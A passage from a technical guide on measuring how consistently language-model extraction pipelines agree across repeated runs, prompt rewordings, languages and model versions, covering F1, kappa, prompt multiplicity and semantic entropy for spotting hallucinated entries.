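The two runs divided only 30 of the 50 judgments into the same issues, although the average number of issues per judgment was again similar, at 1.56 in one run and 1.66 in the other. In the other 20 judgments, at least one issue appeared in only one run. For seven of the 63 issues that appeared in both runs, the two runs had no references in common.

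If a second run changed the list of issues for 40% of the whole collection, about 130,000 judgments would be affected. The sample contained only 50 judgments, so the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

The 73.2% figure covers only references within issues that both runs found. A citation network built from the output would also contain the references of the 35 unmatched issues. If those issues averaged as many references as the shared ones, F1 for all references would be about 57%.

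Piccioli and colleagues give two reasons why their figures may overstate the instability. First, they compared the output before the citation filter had removed references that don't occur in the judgment. Different runs invent different references, so filtering would raise agreement. The filter had removed 36 of 264 citations from the first run. If it removed the same proportion here, and none of the removed references were shared, F1 would rise to about 85%, which is a rough upper limit.

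Second, the alignment was imperfect. The runs phrased issues differently, and one issue in the first run did not always correspond to exactly one in the second. Even when two issues clearly matched, slightly narrower wording in one run could make fewer references relevant. Some of the differences in references therefore came from differences in how the issues were divided or worded.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

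An F1 of 78.3% is hard to judge without knowing how well two careful people agree on the same task. Two experts independently annotated 20 of the 50 judgments, following guidelines they had written together.

| Comparison | Issues, F1 | Citations, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 88.1% | 97.1% |
| Model and one expert | 72.7–83.6% | 73.8–74.8% |
| Two runs of the model | 78.3% | 73.2% |

Agreement among human experts shows how much of the variation comes from the task. If experts disagree about where one legal issue ends and the next begins, perfect agreement between runs would only mean that the model always draws the boundary in the same place. Experts nearly always agreed on citations, and in cases like that, most of the variation between runs comes from the pipeline.

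The experts also disagreed in a different way from the model runs. All 37 issues on the second expert's list were among the 47 on the first's, and the experts differed only in how many minor issues they counted. In the model runs, 15 issues appeared only in the first and 20 only in the second. A stricter definition of an issue might bring the experts closer together but would not necessarily do the same for the runs.

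The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. With only 20 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement on issues is 79.2% to 97.8%, so its lower end is only slightly above the figure for the two runs. For citations, both experts worked from the model's wording of each issue, while each run produced its own wording. This made the experts' task easier and partly explains the gap of about 24 percentage points between 97.1% and 73.2%. The filter could close at most about half of that gap.

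Piccioli and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the gap between the model and the experts is random variation, because two runs differ about as much as a run and an expert. But if each run independently found a random 74% of the experts' citations and filled the rest of its list with its own errors, two runs would share only about 55% of their citations (0.74 × 0.74). They actually shared about 73%, so many errors must have been the same in both runs, and repeating the extraction would not remove those.

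A pipeline's agreement between runs can also exceed human agreement. A fully deterministic pipeline would reach an F1 of 100% with itself, whatever its errors.

### Why kappa can fail

Studies of human raters often report Cohen's kappa instead of simple agreement. It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each rating:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

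A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two experts also rated the model's summaries of 28 issues from 1 to 5. For the form of the summary, they gave the same rating in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. The published averages match these counts:

| | Second expert: 4 | Second expert: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
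| **First expert: 4** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **First expert: 5** | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| **Total** | 2 | 26 | 28 |

Both experts gave nearly every summary a 5, so two people who handed out 5s at those rates without reading anything would often agree. Chance agreement is (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28), or 80.6%. Observed agreement is slightly lower, which makes kappa negative:

(0.7857 − 0.8061) ÷ (1 − 0.8061) = −0.11

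Kappa's denominator is so small that a single rating can change kappa substantially. If both experts had given a 4 to the same summary just once, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have been 0.26. When they rated another part of the output, the outcome of each issue, both experts gave a 5 all 28 times, so chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Piccioli and colleagues therefore rely on exact agreement, agreement within one point and Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed to stay stable when one rating dominates. AC2 was 0.98 for the form of the summary, which reflects the experts' shared view that the summaries were good. The sample contained hardly any bad summaries, so this value can't show that the experts would agree on which ones were bad. Kappa works as intended when ratings are more evenly spread, and it was about 0.9 for the number of accurate citation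 reasons per issue.

A low kappa can also indicate a real problem. Suppose two runs on the 200 company reports each mark five companies as "state-owned" and give the other 195 one other value, but no company is marked "state-owned" by both runs. They agree on 190 companies, or 95%, while kappa is −0.03. The 95% is misleading because the runs don't agree on any state-owned company, which the run-to-run F1 of 0 for "state-owned" shows directly. For fields where one value dominates, the team should report the full table of counts and the F1 of each rare value.

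Kappa doesn't suit open lists of triples, because calculating chance agreement would require a count of the possible triples that both runs left out, and that count has no natural limit. Jaccard overlap and F1 don't use that count.

### Agreement in different tasks

Some extractions repeat much better than the tax pipeline's. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to extract claims from reasoning traces, in which a model works through a logic puzzle. They repeated the extraction three times on the same trace. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.79 for a trace by DeepSeek V3.2, 0.89 for one by Kimi K2 and 0.98 for one by Qwen3. With five other models as extractors, the overlap ranged from 0.65 to 0.98.

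The next table converts the studies' results to a common scale. The conversions are approximate where the source gives an average or a median over pairs.

| What the runs returned | Source | Jaccard overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in a puzzle solution | Berdoz and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 0.79–0.98 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Legal issues in a judgment | Piccioli and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| References within shared issues | Piccioli and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.73 |
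| Entities recalled about the DAX 40 | Giordano and Razniewski | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Entities recalled about Babylon | Giordano and Razniewski | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Entities in a web research report | Pykälä and Kaski | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Web addresses cited in that report | Pykälä and Kaski | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Repeated runs agree less when the model has more freedom to choose what to include. A puzzle claim has a fixed form, such as the number in one cell of a grid, and a pattern-matching program finds some of the claims before the model does. A judgment contains a limited number of issues, but there is no agreed way to divide them. A model that recalls facts about Babylon has no document to limit it, and a web agent can choose among thousands of pages.

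The order is only a rough guide, because the studies used different models and aligned entries differently. An expert matched the legal issues by content, which is more lenient than the exact matching used for the puzzle and Babylon figures. The company reports will probably fall in the upper half of the table, since the documents are fixed and the schema allows only four relations, but this is a guess, and the team's own repeats are much better evidence.

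### Reading the disagreements

A score can't show why two runs differ, so Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that appeared in the first Babylon run but not in the second. Most were missing because an earlier entity was missing. The procedure finds new entities among the objects of earlier triples, so a run that never reaches a king also misses the people and places that appear only in that king's triples. In other cases, the second run had the earlier entity but lacked the relation that led to the next one. The second run also classed "god of wisdom" as ordinary text, so the program never queried the model about it.

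The number of facts about one entity varied just as much. One run returned 14 triples for Hammurabi, and another returned 40, including all 14 from the first. For the Celestial Bull, two runs returned the same seven triples and the other eight returned none. The Hammurabi runs differed in how long the model continued its list, which a follow-up request might fix. In the eight runs without the Bull, the model never reached the subject, so the team would need to request it by name.

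Runs can also disagree because the source is unclear. The two questions with the lowest agreement in Siebers and Frantz's test asked why something was absent or unused, which published papers often leave vague. Siebers and Frantz suggest that a reviewer may be able to treat high variation as a sign that the document is ambiguous or incomplete. For example, if repeated runs extract different head offices for one company, its annual report may name a registered office in one city and an operational headquarters in another.

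The team could take 50 disagreements from its own pipeline and compare each with the report. It should record whether the runs differ in wording, in where one record ends and the next begins, in whether they include an entry, or in the value they give. The team can address differences in wording with a better alignment rule and differences in boundaries with a clearer definition in the prompt. Conflicting values are the most urgent. If two runs name different chief executives for a company that has only one, at least one entry is false.

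## Changing the prompt, the language or the model

The repeats give the team a baseline for judging changes. Suppose the team rewrites the prompt, runs it once and finds that 20% of the entries differ from yesterday's output. The rewrite may have had no effect, because two runs of the old prompt might also differ by 20%. The team should change one thing at a time, and attribute a difference to that change only if it is larger than the differences among the repeats.

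Changing only one thing at a time requires care, because one change can cause others. Switching models can also change the default effort level. If the pipeline searches for relevant passages, a new prompt can change which passages it finds. Reordering the fields of a schema changes the text that precedes each value, which changes the probabilities of the value's tokens.

### Comparing a variant with plain repeats

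Suppose the team runs the old and new prompts five times each on the same reports. It can then compare old runs with each other, new runs with each other, and old runs with new ones. The table gives hypothetical average F1 scores between runs for two possible outcomes.

| Pair of runs | Number of pairs | The new prompt changes nothing | The new prompt changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and old | 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
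| New and new | 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Old and new | 25 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The baseline is 0.85, the average of the first two rows. Lower agreement in the mixed pairs, such as 0.71, is a sign of an effect, but agreement close to the baseline is not.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let pᵢ be the probability that entry i appears in a run of the old prompt, and qᵢ the probability that it appears in a run of the new one. If the runs are independent, the expected number of shared entries is:

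- two old runs: Σ pᵢ²
- two new runs: Σ qᵢ²
- one run of each: Σ pᵢqᵢ

The average of the first two sums exceeds the third by ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². This gap is zero only if every entry is equally likely under both prompts. If Quill Hotels appears in 40% of runs with the old prompt and 90% with the new one, that entry adds 0.125 to the gap. F1 also depends on the length of the lists, so the result is approximate for F1 and is most accurate when both prompts return similar numbers of entries.

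A gap shows that the output changed, but not whether it improved. For that, the team needs reports with a reference list.

### Four changes to one elicitation

Giordano and Razniewski used their plain repeats as a baseline in this way. Besides the runs on Babylon and the DAX 40, they did ten on the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, all with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the DAX 40. Because the baseline depends on the topic, a variant needs to be compared with repeats on the same topic.

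For Babylon, they then changed one setting at a time:

- **Starting entity.** Ten runs began from ten different entities, including King Hammurabi, the goddess Tashmetum and the Hanging Gardens.
- **Temperature.** Ten runs used a temperature of 1.
- **Language.** Ten runs used ten languages, from English to Turkish and Arabic.
- **Model.** Six models each had two runs.

OpenAI's charges for the whole study, including trial runs, came to about $80. The table shows the results for named entities.

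| What changed | Variation in yield | Jaccard overlap | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain repeats) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting entity | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model (only the three that finished) | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.01 | 21.8% |
| Language, with names translated into English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Changing the starting entity had no visible effect. Two runs at temperature 1 shared 32% of the entities found in either, and two runs at temperature 0 shared 33%. Without the plain repeats, an analyst might have blamed the temperature for the low overlap. Overlap is probably low even at temperature 0 because missing one entity also removes everything the program would have found through it, so even rounding can lead two runs to different entities. Temperature may matter more in a single extraction from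 a report, which has no such chain of queries.

Giordano and Razniewski compared runs at temperature 1 with one another and found them about as repeatable as runs at temperature 0. They reported no comparison between the two groups, so the model could still tend to produce different entities at each temperature.

Changing the model had a moderate effect. The overlap was 0.27, well below the baseline of 0.33 (standard deviation 0.02 across pairs). The true effect is probably a little larger, because the six runs include two from each model, so three of the 15 possible pairs compare a model with itself. If the average includes those three pairs, and they agree as well as the plain repeats did, the overlap between different models would be about 0.26 and the share of semantic matches about 48%.

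Part of the drop comes from the difference in list length. Jaccard overlap can't exceed the length of the shorter list divided by that of the longer. GPT-4.1-mini returned about 1,670 entities and Llama 3.3 70B returned 737, so their overlap could be at most 0.44 even if GPT-4.1-mini had found everything Llama did. When two models return lists of very different lengths, the team should also report how much of the shorter list appears in the longer one.

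### Differences between languages

The number of entities varied greatly with the language. The English baseline averaged 1,670 entities, with a standard deviation of 202.

| Language | Entities | Distance from the English average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 412 | −6.2 |
| Arabic | 859 | −4.0 |
| Polish | 1,093 | −2.9 |
| Swedish | 1,546 | −0.6 |
| Spanish | 2,615 | +4.7 |
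| Russian | 6,016 | +21.5 |

The lower count for Swedish is well within the range of the repeated English runs, so it is no evidence of an effect. The other differences are too large to dismiss as noise unless runs in those languages vary much more than runs in English, and one run in each is too few to check that.

The overlap between languages is harder to interpret. Exact matching fails whenever two languages spell a name differently, and Russian and Arabic don't use the Latin alphabet. Translating the names into English raised the overlap only to 0.06, but machine translation can render one name in several ways. The multilingual comparison also used a different embedding model, so a similarity of 0.95 may not mean the same thing as in the English runs. The lists differ so much in length that the Turkish and Russian ones could not have overlapped by more than 0.07. Language clearly affected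 what the model returned, but the figures exaggerate how much the underlying facts differed.

A team can avoid most of this trouble in extraction by comparing register numbers, amounts and dates, which don't depend on the language. Some companies publish the same annual report in two languages, so the team can run both versions through the model.

### Well-known and obscure entities

Output varied most for obscure entities. Giordano and Razniewski grouped the Babylon entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. In the plain repeats, the best-covered quarter had a Jaccard overlap of 0.51 and 72.3% semantic matches, compared with 0.22 and 48.7% for entities that Wikidata lacked. Obscure entities also tended to vary more when they changed the settings.

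A test that uses only famous companies would make an elicitation pipeline look more stable than it is, so the test set should contain small companies in about the same proportion as the full job does.

The study did not measure accuracy. The 6,016 entities in Russian could reflect better coverage of Babylon or more fabricated entities, and agreement scores can't distinguish the two. Giordano and Razniewski also left the wording of the prompt unchanged, apart from translating it.

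### Runs that never ended

All the English runs with GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new entities within about three hours, but some other models were still producing new ones when the researchers stopped them after four days.

| Model | Runs that ended | Average time | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 | 5,689 |
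| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B Instruct | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 5,199 | 16,550 |

Giordano and Razniewski judged most of the extra triples to be hallucinated and found four faults in the output:

- **Invented identifiers.** The models returned codes in Wikidata's style as if they were entities. Llama 4 Scout produced Q768509, for example, and many such codes were made up.
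- **Loops.** Teuken extended a king's name to "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu" and beyond. Each added syllable made a new entity, which the program then queried.
- **Drift.** Llama 4 Scout moved on to Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947.
- **Misclassified phrases.** DeepSeek-R1 treated "section of Babylon" as a named entity.

Teuken also kept returning output in the wrong format, which broke the extraction.

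The Italian, German and French runs with GPT-4.1-mini did not end either, because they kept producing slightly longer names for the same thing. In Italian, "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period", and the program counted both. The amount of web text in a language did not explain the failures, since the English, Russian and Spanish runs all ended.

These failures also affect the comparison between languages and models. The language scores include the partial lists from the three unfinished runs, while the model scores leave out the three models that never finished. If Llama 4 Scout were included, its overlap with GPT-4.1-mini could be at most 0.004, given the lengths of their lists. Models appear to agree better than languages partly because the worst models are missing. A team that compares models should report how many runs failed alongside the agreement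 among those that succeeded.

A model extracting from a fixed report can't move on to new topics in this way, but it can still repeat itself within a list. The team can stop any run that returns, say, three times as many entries as the plain repeat runs and inspect the output.

### Model updates and replacements

Developers often release new versions of their models, and a version that does better overall can do worse on a particular task. Frey, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM capabilities for Knowledge Graph Engineering in 2023*, tested 15 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude on six tasks involving Turtle, a text notation for triples, and SPARQL, a language for querying them. Each model attempted each task at least 20 times, so the comparison did not depend on a single answer.

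In one task, the models had to find the shortest path between two people in a small graph. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 made one mistake in 20 attempts. The June version did clearly worse, and the November version improved on that but still fell short of March. In another task, the models had to find the person whom most others in a graph know. The November version of GPT-4 was almost perfect and beat the earlier versions, while the oldest version of GPT-3.5 beat all the newer GPT-3.5 versions. When the models had to turn a printer's data sheet into triples, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved over the year.

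Several losses came from formatting. One Claude version produced invalid Turtle in almost half of its attempts at the data sheet, and Claude 2.0 and 2.1 put a title or an explanation before the triples despite an instruction not to. A pipeline that discards such output will record the facts as missing, even if the model extracted them correctly. The team should therefore count parsing failures separately when it tests a new version.

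All these models are obsolete, so only the pattern is useful now. Frey and colleagues also saved every response, because providers were already withdrawing the older versions. Researchers can therefore apply a new scoring rule to the output, which they couldn't do with the scores alone.

Saeedizade, Alharbi and colleagues, in *A Framework for Assessing LLM Consistency in Knowledge Engineering*, turned such checks into a framework called CoLLM, which the *Semantic Web Journal* accepted in 2026. Knowledge engineering is the work of building and maintaining ontologies and knowledge graphs. CoLLM applies three tests to a published study:

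1. **Repeatability:** run the study again with the same model.
2. **Update impact:** run it with a newer version of that model.
3. **Replacement:** run it with a different model.

Of 59 experiments based on five recent studies, 48 (81.4%) showed behaviour consistent with the original study. The repeatability test used three runs.

"Consistent" here describes an experiment's result, though individual entries varied to some extent even in consistent cases. Entries can be much less stable than the result, as in the Italian tax pipeline, where the number of issues was stable but the issues themselves were not. The 81.4% is useful to a researcher checking whether a published finding holds up, but the company team can't use it to estimate how many of its 5,000 entries would survive a change of model.

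The percentage also depends on the threshold for passing. One peer reviewer of the first version of Saeedizade and colleagues' paper objected that it did not clearly describe the criteria or justify the thresholds. Another noticed that the abstract gave 81.4% and the conclusion 85%. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of ordinary variation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the value calculated from them. A team that adopts the three tests should use more repeats and write down its threshold before it starts.

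In some of the experiments, switching to another model improved the results on several metrics at once. A difference from the old model's output can therefore be an improvement, and a team should not reject a new model merely because of it.

### Rewordings that keep the request the same

Rewording a prompt tests stability only if the meaning stays the same. Two prompts have the same meaning if a careful reader would accept exactly the same records as correct answers to both. The table applies this criterion to the company reports.

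| Original | Variant | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| "List every customer the report names" | "Give all customers named in the report" | Yes |
| Instructions cover the head office, then ownership | Instructions cover ownership, then the head office | Yes |
| "List every customer the report names" | "List the company's main customers" | No, because small customers no longer belong |
| "Head office, as printed" | "Registered office" | No, because the two can be in different cities |
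| "Empty list if none" | The line is missing | No, because the prompt no longer defines the answer for a report without customers |

The last three variants may be worth testing, but a difference in output would not count as instability. In Barali and Paudel's study of padded lists, for example, telling the model that fewer items were fine reduced the padding because it was a new instruction.

People who write prompts are poor judges of their own rewordings because they know what they meant. The team can give the reworded prompt to a colleague who has not seen the original and ask them to fill in the records it calls for from five reports. If those records differ from the reference records, the rewording may have changed the request.

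The team can create the safest variants without rewording the prompt, by shuffling the worked examples or the definitions of the four relations. Neither change affects what counts as a correct record.

### Prompt multiplicity

A score can stay almost constant across prompts while the answers behind it change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity and measure it in two ways:

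- ambiguity = questions that receive different answers from at least two of the prompts ÷ all questions
- self-consistency of a question = the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer

They tested 16 models on eight sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. For the medical test Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options. For TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt. The table shows results for two of the models. The number after the ± sign is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts.

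| | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |

On Med-HALT, Llama 2 changed its answer to about 60% of the questions depending on the order of the options, twice as many as Llama 3. The two models still had similar accuracy, and it hardly changed with the order for either of them. Changes from wrong to right nearly cancelled out changes from right to wrong, and switching between wrong options doesn't affect accuracy.

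Accuracy with a single prompt also overstates how many facts a model gives reliably. Ganesh and colleagues reported typical accuracy of 25–30% on these two tests, but the models were consistently correct on only 15–20% of the questions.

Ambiguity needs careful reading because it rises with the number of prompts. Suppose a field has two possible values, and each prompt independently returns the usual one with a probability of 95%. The share of fields with at least one disagreement is then:

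1 − 0.95ʳ − 0.05ʳ, for r prompts

This gives an ambiguity of 9.5% for two prompts, 40% for ten and 64% for 20, although the model behaves the same way in each case. Average self-consistency stays at 90.5% regardless of the number of prompts. Two ambiguity figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of prompts.

Ganesh and colleagues class a question as prompt-sensitive if its self-consistency is below 0.8. With five prompts, one answer that differs from the rest is enough to put a question below that threshold. With ten prompts, one differing answer leaves 36 of 45 pairs of answers in agreement, which is exactly 0.8, so the question is not classed as prompt-sensitive.

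Their models chose the option with the most probable text, adjusted for length, instead of sampling an answer. Repeating a prompt would therefore have given nearly identical results, so the differences between prompts account for nearly all the ambiguity. A pipeline that samples its output can give different answers to the same prompt. In the example above, ten repeats of one prompt would produce an ambiguity of 40%. The team should calculate ambiguity for ten repeats of one prompt and for ten differently worded prompts, and attribute only the increase over the repeats to the wording.

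A search step can add to the effect of wording. When Ganesh and colleagues let the models consult Wikipedia passages, more answers became consistently correct. But a paraphrased question often retrieved a different passage, and the passages changed most for questions with unstable answers. To isolate the effect of wording on the model, the team should save the retrieved passages and supply the same ones with every prompt. It can test the search step separately.

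This evidence has limits for extraction because the models date from 2024 or earlier and multiple-choice questions don't let a model omit items or pad a list. For two sets of questions, a program wrote the paraphrases and nobody checked that they kept the meaning, so some of the ambiguity measured on those sets may come from models correctly answering a different question.

### Asking for the same fact another way

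A tester can ask different questions about the same fact instead of rewording the instructions. "Which companies does Brindle Dairy supply?" and "Who supplies Halden Stores?" have different answers, but both depend on the same triple. If a model includes Halden Stores in its first answer but omits Brindle Dairy from its second, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete.

*Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) automated this approach with a tool called KonTest, which builds equivalent queries from a knowledge graph and looks for answers that contradict each other or the ontology. Checking answers against each other is called metamorphic testing, and it needs no reference answer. KonTest found 1,917 errors, with 19.2% of its test inputs exposing one. The models tested were Falcon, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the rate may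 not hold for current models, but the method works with any model.

Facts with a single short answer are the easiest to test. *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (2024) describes an experiment on the birth dates of well-known people, using prompts that differ only in minor details. A program can compare two dates exactly, so aligning the answers adds no errors.

Asking a model about one fact is a different task from asking it to list facts. A model that leaves Quill Hotels out of a list of customers may still confirm, when asked directly, that it is a customer. The disagreement would reveal an omission, but it would not show that the extraction prompt is unstable. The team should therefore use direct questions to find suspicious entries, and test stability by comparing lists only with other lists.

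### Requiring a correct answer every time

Current models answer almost all simple questions correctly, but even a low error rate produces many errors when a pipeline asks thousands of questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of each question.

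The shortfall reflects inconsistency more than inability. For every group of related questions, each of the five models could produce a correct answer in at least one of several attempts. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was much larger for weaker models, and ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the smallest gap, was consistently correct on 92.4% of the groups.

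The drop from about 97% to 86% does not measure sensitivity to wording, because requiring several correct answers in a row would lower the score even if the questions were identical. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four out of four right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The exam's variants also change more than the wording. Faisal describes groups of one original question and three variations that alter the wording, the objects or the layout. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would compare four runs of one question with one run of each of four paraphrases.

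The failure rates are also higher than they would be for a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. This is a reason to test scanned pages and charts in the company reports separately from ordinary text.

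### Choosing variants for the company reports

The team should start by testing changes it might make or can't prevent. Each test requires holding something constant, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Change | Hold constant | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Schema, examples and retrieved passages | A paraphrase that changes the request |
| Order of the examples | The examples themselves | Too few orders to tell the effect from noise |
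| Language of the report | Model, prompt and schema | Names that fail to match across languages |
| New version of the model | Prompt, effort level and parser | Formatting errors that look like omissions |
| Different model | Prompt, schema and documents | Failed runs that drop out of the average |

Testing one change at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. In Usman's experiments, the same schema with required fields made GPT-5.5 invent values but made Claude Haiku 4.5 refuse the task. If the team adopts a new model, it should compare its two prompts again, because the prompt that worked better with the old model may not work better with the new one.

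## What agreement between runs says about correctness

After running the repeats and variants, the team has several outputs for each report and can count how many contain each entry. If recurrence were good evidence that an entry is correct, the team could accept the entries that appear in every run and check only the rest.

### Why invented entries tend to vary

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the usual argument for trusting agreement between runs. Training text mentions Lionel Messi many times, so after "Lionel Messi is a" a model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities. Repeated samples will therefore agree about Messi and differ about John Smith.

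In extraction, the document can make the correct answer much more probable than the others. If an annual report gives Leeds as the head office, "Leeds" has a high probability in every run. If the report gives no city, the runs may return Rotterdam, London and Utrecht. Agreement stops being evidence of correctness when something makes one wrong answer much more probable than the others.

The simplest method built on this argument is self-consistency voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced for reasoning problems in a 2023 paper. It samples several answers from one model at a temperature above 0 and keeps the most common one. (This is different from the self-consistency score of Ganesh and colleagues.) For a list of triples, the equivalent is to keep each triple that appears in more than half of the runs.

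SelfCheckGPT keeps one output and compares each of its sentences with 20 further samples. In one version, a judge model decides whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. If 15 samples support a sentence and five do not, its score is 0.25.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, written by GPT-3. Annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected the false sentences better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

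Lists cause a problem that this test did not cover. Two runs contradict each other if one names London as a company's only head office and the other names Leeds, but if only one run lists Quill Hotels as a customer, the other may have left it out. In the earlier example, Quill Hotels appeared in four of ten runs, so a check against those runs would give this true entry a score of 0.6.

### Semantic entropy on five answers

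Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. For example, a team could ask a model five times where Velmark Foods has its head office and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies.

| Answer | Cluster |
|---|---|
| "Rotterdam" | A |
| "It is in Rotterdam" | A |
| "Velmark's head office is in Rotterdam" | A |
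| "London" | B |
| "Utrecht" | C |

1. **Sample.** The program collects several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. **Cluster.** It puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. "The Netherlands" would form a cluster of its own, because "Rotterdam" implies it but not the reverse.
3. **Calculate the entropy.** With p as the share of answers in each cluster:

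semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

The shares here are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing, and 1.61 if all five differed in meaning. A program that compared exact wording would count five different answers and output 1.61.

This version uses only counts. The full version also uses the probability of each answer's tokens, but the two performed similarly. Farquhar and colleagues scored the full version by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning.

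Clustering can raise false alarms. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two others. The method put the year and the full date in different clusters, so it flagged a correct answer. A team should reduce dates to the same precision before comparing them.

Longer outputs need an extra step, because one sample may describe a person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This separates uncertainty about a fact from variation in which facts the model includes. A team could turn "Brindle Dairy, has head office in, Leeds" into a question in the same way.

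An entropy of 0 doesn't show why the answers agree. Five answers of "Rotterdam" would score 0 even if the head office were in London.

### Wrong entries that recur

One cause of repeated errors is a misconception in the training text. Ganesh and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct who was the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The model kept choosing Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. The researchers suggest that the better-known story is more common online.

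Ambiguous instructions can have the same effect. If a report gives both a registered office and an operational headquarters, the model may choose the registered office every time. A schema that requires a value, as in Usman's tests, can also lead the model to invent the same value in most runs.

Two versions of a model can make the same mistake, one more consistently than the other. Ganesh and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version a question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, then shuffled the answer options. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order changed, while the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Ordinary benchmarks test each question once, so they would count the two errors as equal.

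The share of errors that repeat depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, most errors persisted across prompts, as expected from a test built around popular misconceptions. On the medical test Med-HALT, most errors varied, often between different numbers. Wiki-FACTOR, which draws on Wikipedia, had many errors of both kinds. A team therefore can't rely on the share from a benchmark and needs to check a sample of its own stable entries.

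Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four detection scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They compared average scores across 16 models on the same three benchmarks, which makes 12 comparisons. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none on TruthfulQA.

Their conclusion that such methods detect consistency and not correctness is somewhat too strong, since half of the comparisons found a difference in correctness. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, their SelfCheck score comes from asking the model once whether its answer is correct, without drawing further samples.

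Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy separately on the two kinds of error, using four models and two question sets.

| Wrong answers in the test | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Meaning changed between samples | 0.82–0.92 |
| Same meaning in all samples | 0.36–0.54 |

The second result follows partly from the definition. An error that never varies has an entropy close to 0, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less reliable. The result still matters in practice because stronger models have a larger share of repeated errors.

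### What a vote keeps and discards

Suppose an entry appears in a run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability that it appears in at least two of three runs is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

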